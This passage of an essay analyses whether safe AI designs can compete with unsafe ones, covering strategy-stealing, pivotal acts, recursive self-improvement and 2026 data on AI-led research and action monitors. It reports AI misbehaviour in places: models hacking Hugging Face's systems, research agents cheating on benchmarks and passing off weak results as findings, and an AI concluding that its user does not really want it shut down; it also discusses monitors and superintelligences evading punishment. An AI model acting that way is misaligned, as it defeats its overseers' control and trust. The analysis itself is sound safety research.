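It isn't always obvious whether a safety measure causes a one-off loss or slows growth. A six-week delay before training is a one-off loss. Needing twice the computing power for every task may also look like a fixed overhead, but if both sides reinvest what they earn, halving productivity halves growth, so an aligned side that would have grown by 20% a year grows by 10%. A proportional reduction in growth also matters more as the economy speeds up. A design that grows a tenth more slowly than its rival falls short by 1 percentage point of growth a year when the rival grows by 10%, and by about 7 points when the rival doubles its resources every year (taking both as continuous rates).

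Caring about people may slow an AI's growth. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI variants that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned variants leave some of their resources to humans, while misaligned variants keep everything, so the misaligned ones spread unless somebody punishes them. A population of aligned AIs is stable only if the expected punishment is at least as large as the share that aligned variants leave to humans. If that share is 20% and enforcers catch half of the misaligned variants, they have to take at least 40% of the resources of each one they catch. Even a perfectly capable safe design would lose under weaker enforcement. The result depends on strictly proportional growth, which is plausible for software that copies itself onto rented computers but less so for a company that needs customers' trust.

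### Uneven ability within one system

So far the comparison has been between aligned and unaligned AIs. In 2020 Hubinger defined a version of the condition that applies to a single AI training method, even if no rival exists.

Hubinger starts with *optimisation power*, a measure of how hard it would be to do as well by luck. Suppose we have a distribution of possible actions, ranked by how well they serve a goal. If a random draw has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being at least as good as the chosen action, the choice has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimisation power. To measure a whole model, Hubinger compares it with a procedure that picks at random from the best fraction *q* of actions. The model's optimisation power is −log₂ *q* for the *q* at which the procedure does as well as the model.

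A training method is compatible with strategy-stealing if the models it produces have about the same optimisation power whichever goal the developers choose. More precisely, the standard deviation of optimisation power should be small across the goals people might really want their AI to pursue. Measuring this power in bits lets us compare easy and hard goals fairly, because being in the top 0.1% of actions means the same thing for both.

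Suppose one training method produces 20 bits of optimisation power for making money and 20 for improving public health. Another produces 30 bits for making money and 16 for public health. The second has a higher average, 23 against 20, but its standard deviation is 7 instead of 0. With the second method, anyone who has both goals gets far more from resources put into making money, so the resources tend to go there.

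Hubinger's example is an AI that tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, tells it. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but he also wants other people to be happy and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, he might give it a lot of power to make money without realising that those other goals will be neglected. Or he might realise it and have no choice, because Google's competitors are using similar systems. The goals that are easiest to measure will probably be favoured, since today's training methods work best on them.

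Another researcher asked why people couldn't just tell the AI not to push too hard on the goals it understands until it has learned the others. That seemed a reasonable solution for someone with no competitors. But holding back costs Google money, so the solution only works for Pichai if the other companies hold back too.

Hubinger's condition is separate from competitiveness, since an AI that is equally useless for every goal satisfies it. But it affects how to interpret task scores. A design that is 10% worse than its rivals at everything may serve its users' values better than one that matches those rivals at making money but is terrible at everything hard to measure, even though the second looks more competitive on most benchmarks.

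### Can an AI that follows instructions keep up?

Dai's main objection is that some safety features seem to rule out strategy-stealing. A corrigible AI acts on its users' short-term preferences, so the users have to do the long-term planning, while an unaligned AI does superhuman planning of its own. Dai compares the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman opponent. The user may know that the opponent is taking better positions, but can only respond by handing every decision to an AI that plays directly to win.

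Christiano replied that he meant preferences more like "make me money, and make sure I remain in control of the company and its profits" than short-term ones such as "start a car company". An AI that understood this kind of request could look for whatever resources are useful for many long-term goals. If the user would expect the resources other agents gather to be more valuable, the AI would serve the user better by gathering those instead.

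Dai objected that Christiano used a narrow notion of short-term preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and a much broader one to argue that it would be competitive. The objection has some merit. An AI that does exactly what its user asks is easy to supervise, but it can't pursue a strategy that the user would never think of. An AI that works out what the user would want after careful reflection can, but Dai pointed out that it might also conclude that the user doesn't really want to shut it down. Christiano said that developers might want to make the AI accept correction in every case, even when the user would prefer otherwise on reflection.

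The exchange makes strategic planning the most worrying task on the list, though it doesn't prove that safe and unsafe AIs must differ in this way. A safe AI could match its rivals at programming without becoming harder to supervise, but matching them at planning over decades probably makes supervision harder, because people can't easily judge whether such a plan is good.

### Stopping the minority instead of copying it

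Copying is only one of the majority's options. Christiano says that in practice a large coalition of humans can stop a minority from doing something bad. If 1% of AIs gain power through blackmail, the other 99% can ban it, confiscate the proceeds and shut the offenders down instead of learning blackmail themselves.

If this works, a safe design has to be good at noticing what unsafe systems do and at helping people stop them, but it doesn't have to match them on every task. The growth problem also goes away, because even a 10-point handicap doesn't matter if the majority acts within the first few decades. Enforcers have the same role in the mutualism model, where a big enough punishment keeps the aligned population stable.

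The majority can stop the minority only if it knows the minority exists. One critic of Christiano's argument thought that today's technology favours attackers, so a hidden group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of winning by striking first. That figure is a guess, but the point about secrecy doesn't depend on it.

Enforcement also requires the majority to stay stronger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) finds that humans do well when a government can credibly punish a superintelligence, and much worse when the superintelligence is strong enough to undo or evade any punishment. In the second case, the superintelligence earns more by taking what humans own than by trading with them, so it never trades, though it may take only part of what they have because they can flee. A majority of resources is therefore useful against many small offenders,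 but much less useful against one system far more capable than everyone else's.

The majority also has to want to act. The 99% are countries and companies that compete with each other, and each might prefer using an unsafe system to helping stop it. So the growth table is a reasonable warning of what happens while they disagree.

### Values that lose even with equal AI

Carlsmith asks whether good values could lose even if the people who hold them had AI as capable as everyone else's. He distinguishes two alignment taxes. The first is the disadvantage of having to get an AI to pursue good goals at all, which technical alignment research tries to reduce. The second comes from the goals themselves, since an AI that refuses to lie, cheat or cause suffering can't use strategies that depend on these things. Better alignment research can't remove the second tax, because an AI that would do anything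 to win would no longer have good values.

Carlsmith also separates two kinds of bad competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both can gain from an agreement if they find one they can trust. In other contests, the winner likes the way things are. His example is "locust-like" values, which consist only in growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning an entire galaxy makes the trip to the next one 1% faster. Neither a human civilisation nor a paperclip maker would burn it, because both want to use the galaxy for something. The locusts would, and nobody could offer them a deal to stop, because burning resources is what they want.

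Few people expect to meet such beings soon, but Carlsmith thinks milder versions already have an advantage, because anyone who starts to value power for its own sake tends to gain more of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that states that don't prioritize gathering power are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if their AI is aligned.

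Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the locusts as opponents, because he can search all possible values for ones that would beat his own. Real competitors may never be that extreme. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that territory in space is easier to defend than to attack. Doing nothing about the locusts would then lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of such confidence about wars that nobody has fought. The commenter also worried about other threats, such as a small group with the technology to destroy everything, or a race to launch space probes that would disadvantage people who stop to think.

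The most demanding test is whether a safe design can match unsafe AI on every task. If that includes deception, threats and wasteful expansion, every design worth calling safe will fail. Failing on those tasks isn't a good reason to reject a design, but it is a reason to make sure somebody can stop the systems that pass. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the best futures would require limiting competition a good deal, despite the danger that the limits lead to tyranny or stagnation.

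## Is it enough to match them on the tasks that decide who holds power?

A safe design that loses on most tasks might still be good enough if it can do the few tasks that decide who controls the future. Proponents of this view disagree about which tasks those are. Some mean a single action that ends the competition. Others think nearly everything depends on AI research, because a lead there soon becomes a lead everywhere else.

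### One action that ends the competition

Alignment researchers call such an action a *pivotal act*. The usual example is shutting down all rival AI projects, as in Dai's pivotal tool story. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, requires the act to make a large positive difference a billion years later. Since late 2021, researchers have used the term for events that secure a win for humanity or drastically raise the chance of one.

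Arbital defines "pivotal" strictly because almost any project can claim some connection to saving the world. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it isn't pivotal because the race to build powerful AI would continue. Making a billion dollars on the stock market isn't pivotal either. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a disastrous one. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but raising it from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be highly desirable.

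In the entry's most detailed example, developers have an AI that can build molecular machines, but they have kept it from modelling human minds in any detail. They ask it for a device that scans human brains and simulates them at high speed, then use the device to run copies of fifty researchers 10,000 times faster than normal. At that rate, a century of thinking takes less than four days. The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail, but they would be working much faster than their competitors. Hubinger tentatively makes much the same suggestion, that STEM AI might help people emulate a brain.

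The AI in this example needs extraordinary engineering skill but little else. It can be hopeless at persuasion, business and even AI research. Rivals matter mainly because the developers have to finish before somebody else builds a dangerous system.

Extra ability even counts against such a design. Arbital's *Minimality principle* assumes that every increase in the power of the first sufficiently advanced AI adds some danger. That AI should therefore carry out the least dangerous plan that stops the AIs built after it from destroying the world six months later. The entry judges a plan's danger by the thinking it requires from the AI, not by how risky its physical steps look. For example, building strange machines in a laboratory might take less dangerous thinking than winning a worldwide campaign for AI regulation, which sounds milder but may need an AI that can steer millions of people.

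The same rule applies inside the system. If searching every field of knowledge at once for strategies is dangerous, the AI should usually search within one field, and its operators should approve each wider search and check the results.

So a design can fail by being either too weak for the act or more powerful than it requires. Arbital's example of an "AI" that is perfectly safe but too weak is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it.

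### Is any act both safe enough and strong enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that an AI system weak enough to be safe for that reason would be too weak to stop everyone else from building AGI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, quotes the argument at length. Yudkowsky reasoned that people can't stop everyone else with the abilities they already have, because other actors of about the same strength oppose them. A developer would therefore need a system that can do things no human could work out how to do.

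Yudkowsky's example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He has said he doesn't actually plan this and uses the example to be frank about how frightening any sufficient act would be.

According to this argument, pivotal acts may still be possible, but limiting an AI to one task won't make it safe if the task is big enough to matter. The developers would still have to align a system capable of killing everyone. If that is right, matching rivals only on the decisive task saves some work on capabilities but leaves most of the safety problem unsolved.

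The fact that people can't do something today doesn't seem to show that it needs superhuman thinking, though, because it may just take too many hours. Suppose a project needs 10,000 years of one researcher's work, but a competent person could do any single step. Fifty people would need 200 years. If they could divide the work, 100,000 copies of an AI that works at a human pace would need about five weeks, and none would have to be cleverer than a person. But rivals can rent the same cheap labour, so the project would have to finish before they catch up, or be something they have no reason to oppose.

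In 2021, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo proposed to Yudkowsky that the pivotal act could be to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing nanomachines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in tremendous detail. By the minimality principle, then, alignment research is one of the last tasks to give to an AI, though other people see it as the most benign.

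### Many actors instead of one

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that there are no weak pivotal acts, and concludes that no single institution should try to carry out a strong one. He had already argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that the plan of using safe AGI to shut down all other AI projects by force harms the institutions that adopt it. A laboratory that intends to burn everyone's chips frightens other laboratories into trying to carry out their own version of the plan first. It also has to employ people who are willing to break property laws and violate borders, and its chief executive might reasonably wonder whether they would one day use an AI against the company.

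Critch prefers a *pivotal process*, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. His example is an "AI immune system" in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices sends out electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed all this, it would be a pivotal act. If instead one group designed the emitters and various governments installed them in their own territory, the change would happen piece by piece and alarm people less. Critch admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict that humanity will manage it.

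Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the plan sounds less scary only because it is vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. Another commenter thought such an emitter would in practice be a missile, so a false alarm would mean launching one, possibly into China or Russia. A third pointed out that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complicated, and that complicated software is usually hackable.

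These objections weaken the example more than they weaken the idea of dividing the work. The immune system has two parts, better security and the emitters, and better security is much easier to accept. A safe design that is excellent at finding and repairing software flaws could contribute to security without being able to do any other task on the list. It would have to be at least as good at this as the AIs attacking the software, so dividing the work among many actors shortens the list of tasks for each design without lowering the standard on any of them.

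Paul Christiano goes further in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period through several contributions, none of which has to be decisive alone: advancing alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat, and using up the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI could otherwise exploit to grow explosively. A developer with enough power to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly governments would respond.

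Their most important disagreement is about timing. Christiano expects AI to become useful for research gradually, first by generating ideas, noticing problems with them and suggesting changes. He thinks that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He also expects that people will be able to check this work, because verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development.

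Christiano says he states his disagreements with Yudkowsky mostly without argument, and he concedes some of Yudkowsky's points. He agrees that AI could go from doing a tiny minority of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years, so the period in which AI is useful but not yet dangerous might be short. One argument in the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is that the hard part would be stopping at a system that can do research on its own but isn't yet much more competent than humans. A developer who stops needs rivals who also stop, or a large enough lead to get the safety work done first.

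### Why a shortfall in AI research compounds

If Christiano is right, the decisive task is ordinary research, done with better and better tools. A weak sales assistant loses its developer some sales, but a weak research assistant makes the developer's next model worse, and the developer then uses that model to do the research for the one after it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this loop. Its basic quantity is *algorithmic efficiency*, which is high when it takes little computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The authors measure each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and the amount of computing power fixed, progress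 keeps accelerating if

(effect of algorithms on finding new algorithms) + (effect of algorithms on capability) × (effect of capability on finding new algorithms) > 1.

The first term is usually below 1 because ideas become harder to find. If the whole sum is also below 1, each improvement speeds up research by too little to make up for this, and growth gradually slows. Growth is steady if the sum is exactly 1 and accelerates if it is above 1.

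We can use the model to calculate how far behind a research handicap would leave a developer. Suppose two developers start level, with the same fixed staff and computing power, but the safe developer finds improvements 10% more slowly whenever the two have equally good algorithms. If *E* is the sum above and stays constant, the safe developer's efficiency relative to its rival's eventually approaches 0.9 to the power 1/(1 − *E*).

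| Strength of the loop (*E*) | Safe developer's efficiency relative to the rival's, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 12% |
| 1 or more | Falls towards zero |

The safe developer would fall behind gradually. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If both developers started at roughly that pace with *E* at 0.9, the safe developer would have 85% of the rival's efficiency after two years and 61% after ten. It would lose less if it could copy the rival's methods.

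So it matters a lot how close the real loop is to 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it reaches 1 if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their back-of-the-envelope figure since the launch of coding agents is about 9%. That suggests progress isn't yet accelerating by itself, and that a small research handicap would currently set a developer back, but not decisively. The 9% relies on existing reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also think the productivity gain per point has been rising.

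Bottlenecks could keep the loop weak. Research needs human judgment, good data, and computing power both for experiments and for running the AI, and a shortage of any of these limits what a better AI can contribute. This helps a safe design that is somewhat worse at research, because a rival short of computing power for experiments gains less from its better AI.

But some bottlenecks are safety work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic as its AI model Claude generates more code. The company describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If a change to a program takes nine hours to write and one hour to review, skipping the review saves 10% of the time. If AI reduces the writing to one hour, skipping the review saves 50%.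 A safety measure that used to add little delay can therefore become the main thing slowing a developer down.

### How good was AI at research in 2026?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on its own work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which the company built from internal records such as Slack messages. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large pieces of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

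Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that the company measured had reached AL5.

All of this is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges in its post on the index that it used its own models to make the ratings. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the outside evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit will also monitor key metrics. Even an accurate index wouldn't measure how much faster the research goes. Claude could be leading only the easiest quarter of the work, while progress still depends on the rest.

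According to the same disclosure, about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out, usually within seconds. Mint reports that the monitor blocked one in 47,000 actions, which is roughly 21,000 out of more than a billion. A separate system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed around 50 to people. This kind of monitoring apparently slows research very little, but the figures don't show how many harmful actions it missed.

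In September, OpenAI made a similar claim in its post *Research acceleration*, announcing that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and direct the work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a person still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI had also paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

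Experiments provide better evidence than a company's rating of its own work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training. A method had to improve every one of several benchmarks to score above zero. The researchers disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents.

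The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help them.

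The comparison flatters the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people got one attempt and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which did well by luck. Two of the three authors work at Anthropic, whose model they tested. But the cost is striking. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees against $150 for a researcher, so a full run of five agents for 48 hours costs about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. (This leaves out the cost of training the small models.)

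A safe design might benefit from such agents if they make alignment training take fewer resources. In an early trial by Chen and colleagues, agents running another Anthropic model trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 examples, they brought its alignment scores close to those of the released model, although these scores cover only the ten faults.

Many research questions have no benchmark to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an agent each question, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as conference reviewers.

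The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' but tested them on tiny or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their model credits unspent, even though their own AI reviewers had never accepted the papers.

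Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work. They might also have preferred their own approach. Nearly all of the same failures occurred when one study was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, so the agent software probably doesn't explain them. Still, both developers have since released stronger models.

Kirgis and colleagues' main experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that beat the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study. Its performance seems to depend a lot on whether somebody has already defined success as a number. This is a problem for the hope that AI will speed up alignment and capabilities together. Much of capabilities research has such numbers, like a test score or the cost of reaching it, but some of the most important alignment questions don't, such as whether a system much smarter than its supervisors is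 honest with them.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AIs doing it aren't trying to sabotage anything. Alignment research includes vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. The AIs' results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither humans nor other AIs notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that they had aligned the next system. This undercuts Christiano's point about checking, which is strongest in fields where a bad solution visibly fails. Even with clear benchmarks and a monitor that read the agents' code, Chen and colleagues had to exclude 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, such as secretly using benchmark data.

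### Can a system be strong only where it counts?

The approach assumes that developers can build a system that matches its rivals on decisive tasks and stays weaker, and therefore safer, on others. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, doubts that this is easy. An AGI uses the same general machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a separate module for each, so nobody can set the two abilities at different levels.

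Benchmark scores tend to rise together. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. The single combination of test scores on which the models differed most accounted for 78% of the variation among base models and 71% among chat models. For chat models, the average correlation between two tests was 0.675. By comparison, the correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 0.815.

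This is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view than it looks. The largest models had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the smallest, and a larger model is usually better at everything. Nobody had tried to make any of them lopsided. The tests also didn't include agents doing research, breaking into computers or persuading people, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The result shows what happens when developers pursue general ability, which is what most of them want, but not how lopsided a system could be if someone were determined to make it so.

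A correlation of 0.675 also leaves plenty of room for a model to do better on one test than on another. Its square is about 0.46, so a model's standing on one test accounts for a little less than half of the variation on another. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that AI will improve quickly at narrow research tasks, such as making algorithms more efficient, without improving as much at the broader tasks on which the economy depends. Such a system could match its rivals at AI research and still be mediocre at accounting.

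Weakness at accounting doesn't make a research system safe, though. Developers would most like to leave out the abilities to deceive people, break into computers and plan over long periods, and these seem much closer to research than accounting is. A good AI researcher has to write code, find flaws in complicated systems, and keep working towards a goal for weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents' main weaknesses were poor judgment, bad use of time, and failure to change course. Fixing those would make an agent better at alignment research and at any other project it pursued for six days without supervision.

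Leaving out knowledge about people might be more practical, as in the brain-scanning example, but the alignment researcher in Yudkowsky's reply to Ngo needs that knowledge. A developer who wants help with alignment can therefore leave out fewer abilities than one who wants only new materials or faster chips. The remaining option is to restrict what the system may do, by denying it internet access, monitoring every action and requiring human approval before its code runs. These limits can work on a system with any set of skills, but its safety then depends on them holding against an AI that is good at finding flaws in software.

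## Is it enough to match them on the work that people pay for?

Most people who buy AI want it to write code, answer customers or check a contract. A safe design that does these things as well as its competitors can earn money and spread, whether or not it could win a war. This is the idea behind Hubinger's performance test, which is based on economic niches. The test doesn't require a design to be capable of blackmail or conquest, but it still covers far more than a single decisive act or AI research alone.

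These niches differ somewhat from today's jobs. Nobody pays a person to reread every maintenance log in a factory each night, because it would cost too much, but an AI might do it for a few cents. So a design can match its rivals on all the work people pay for now and still lose to them on work that becomes worth paying for only when AI makes it cheap.

### Three designs that leave work undone

Imitative amplification may be weak at more than fine motor control. According to Hubinger, how well it can think depends on what a huge tree of people could do if each of them could pass parts of a question to others, who could do the same. In theory, training brings the model closer and closer to such a tree. If people can always break a hard problem into easier ones, the design can solve whatever they want advanced AI for. But some problems may need an insight that people can't reach by dividing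 up the work. The design would then fail at some thinking tasks too, and those are probably among the most valuable ones.

*Microscope AI* has a different weakness. Developers train a model only to predict some set of data, then use transparency tools to check that it isn't pursuing any aim and to read what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make better decisions, and the AI itself never acts. Hubinger thinks this has a real chance of competing if the main use of AGI is to make a small number of important decisions, such as those of a chief executive or an AI researcher. It won't help where there are many small decisions and hiring a person to make each one is too expensive.

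For example, if someone who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes to apply what the microscope shows, each decision costs $10. That is negligible for a company choosing where to build a factory, but far too much for deciding whether an email is spam, which an ordinary AI might do for a tenth of a cent. Hubinger mentions two things that might help. Customers may pay extra for a human decision-maker, because people find it easier to negotiate with a person. And people might learn enough from the microscope to build other safe systems for the small decisions.

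The last of the three, *narrow reward modelling*, produces a system for one kind of work. People rate an agent's behaviour, a second model learns from the ratings what to reward, and the agent trains on those rewards. The agent also learns to stop when it meets a situation too different from its training. One advantage is that people only have to judge the work, not show how to do it. But the version that is easiest to check may be one where the agent optimises only for the immediate reward at each step. That version would suit proofreading better than a sales campaign whose results take months to appear.

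Hubinger thinks the competitiveness of narrow reward modelling depends on whether truly general AI is feasible and economically necessary. He refers readers to Eric Drexler on that question.

### Many services or one agent?

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that the economy doesn't need a general agent. He describes *comprehensive AI services*, in which each system does a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing a program, with limited time and resources. Services can use other services and develop new ones. Together they could do any job people want done, including new kinds of job, without any of them having long-term goals. Drexler thinks a general agent would therefore add little.

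His argument requires new services to be cheap to make. If each one takes 100 hours of expert feedback at $60 an hour, it costs $6,000. A niche worth a million dollars a year will get its own service, but one worth $500 a year won't, unless AI can provide most of the feedback. A general system could serve thousands of such niches from the start.

The best-known counterargument, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, came three years before Drexler's report. It compares agents with *tools*, AIs that give information or advice and leave the acting to people. Branwen argued that having a person approve each step makes the work slower and more expensive, so competitors who let their AI act will take the business. He also argued that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can choose which data to look at, which calculation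 to run or which experiment to try learns more from the same resources.

This is a strong argument against Microscope AI, at least outside the few big decisions. It is weaker against Drexler, because his services can act. A booking service can buy the ticket without asking anyone, as long as its task ends there. The disagreement is about long projects, where something has to decide which service to use next. If a person decides, Branwen's bottleneck returns, but a service that plans and supervises the others for months begins to look like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

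Usage data supports Branwen's point about delegation. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared people using Claude in a chat window or in Cowork, its tool for office work, with those using Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges in chat and Cowork. In Claude Code, the median session had a single human prompt. Across all kinds of work, people gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference came from delegating more on the same tasks. The products attract different people, so some of the difference probably reflects who uses them.

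But people seem to stay involved in more valuable work. In chat and Cowork, users took about 1.5 times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations as in conversations about the tasks of worse-paid ones, and Claude also wrote more per turn. Staying involved makes sense when mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it gets the whole job right only 67% of the time. Bounded services make it easier to check the work between steps.

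### How much does a gap on a few tasks cost?

Economists often describe how tasks combine into a finished product with a *constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function*. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is infinite, tasks are perfect substitutes, and if it is close to zero, every task is essential and extra work on some does almost nothing to make up for too little work on another.

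Suppose a safe design equals its rival on 90% of the work and has relative performance *b* on the other 10%. Its output compared with its rival's is

(0.9 + 0.1 × *b*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

When σ is 1, this becomes *b*^0.1. The table shows results for a design that is half as good at the remaining tasks (*b* = 0.5), and for one that can't do them, so a person does them at a tenth of the speed (*b* = 0.1). In the last column, nobody does them.

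| Elasticity of substitution | Half as good on 10% | A person does the 10%, ten times slower | Nobody does the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| 1 | 93% | 79% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 53% | 0% |

A design that can do every task but is worse at a few loses little, whatever the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it can't do those few at all, it may lose almost nothing or almost everything, depending on that elasticity.

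The 53% is easiest to understand in terms of time. Suppose a job takes the rival ten hours. The safe design does nine hours of that work equally fast, but a person has to do the rest, which takes them ten hours. The job takes 19 hours instead of 10, so the safe design works at 10/19, or 53%, of the rival's speed, as Amdahl's law predicts.

The table shows output when customers divide their spending as before, but they can adapt. If they raise the share that goes to the slow part from 10% to about 26%, then at an elasticity of 0.5 they get 68% of the rival's output, up from 53%.

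The right elasticity of substitution between tasks depends on the customer. An advertising agency whose AI can't make videos can sell more posters instead, so its tasks are fairly good substitutes, but an architect whose AI can't check whether a building will stand up can't sell the design. The economy as a whole is usually more flexible than a single project, because people can buy less of whatever stays expensive.

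The kind of safety measure matters as well. A design that is 5% worse at everything produces 95% of its rival's output at any elasticity. This uniform shortfall seems a better model of a developer who is a few months late. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, who judged AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. It found that AI improves continuously and broadly, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow sets of tasks. A late developer would therefore probably be a little behind on almost every kind of office work.

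Refusing certain subjects does create a gap on a few tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how outside testers ran into the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When the testers counted refusals as failures, the model's overall score on one set of tests dropped only to about 75%. But on a test of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93% to 56%, and its rank fell from second to 94th.

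In another test of agents, the safeguards handed some tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Fable 5 succeeded on 22.8% of the tasks it did itself, the older model succeeded on 17.6% of those it took over, and the combined rate was 22.0%, which means the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. A refusal puts the customer in the last column of the table, while a weaker substitute puts them closer to the first. So developers can greatly reduce the commercial cost of a safeguard by having a safe substitute answer instead.

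### Customers who use several vendors

The table is also based on a customer who uses one system for everything. A customer who can use several might give the safe design 90% of the work and use a rival or an open-weight model for the rest. If moving work between the two systems reduces output by 3%, the customer gets 97% of what the rival alone would provide, compared with 53%, and the safe developer loses a tenth of the business instead of all of it.

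However, the same customer could buy everything from the rival and get 100%, so matching the rival on 90% of the work is not quite enough to win that 90%. The safe design has to offer something worth more than the 3%, such as a lower price or fewer mistakes.

How hard it is to switch vendors depends a lot on the work. A customer can easily order a logo from one company and a translation from another. It is harder to replace an agent in the middle of a two-day project, when it has access to the customer's files and has already made dozens of decisions. So if Branwen is right that agents win, customers will find it harder to mix vendors, and a gap on a few tasks will hurt the safe design more. Mixing will be easy if the market instead looks like Drexler's collection of services.

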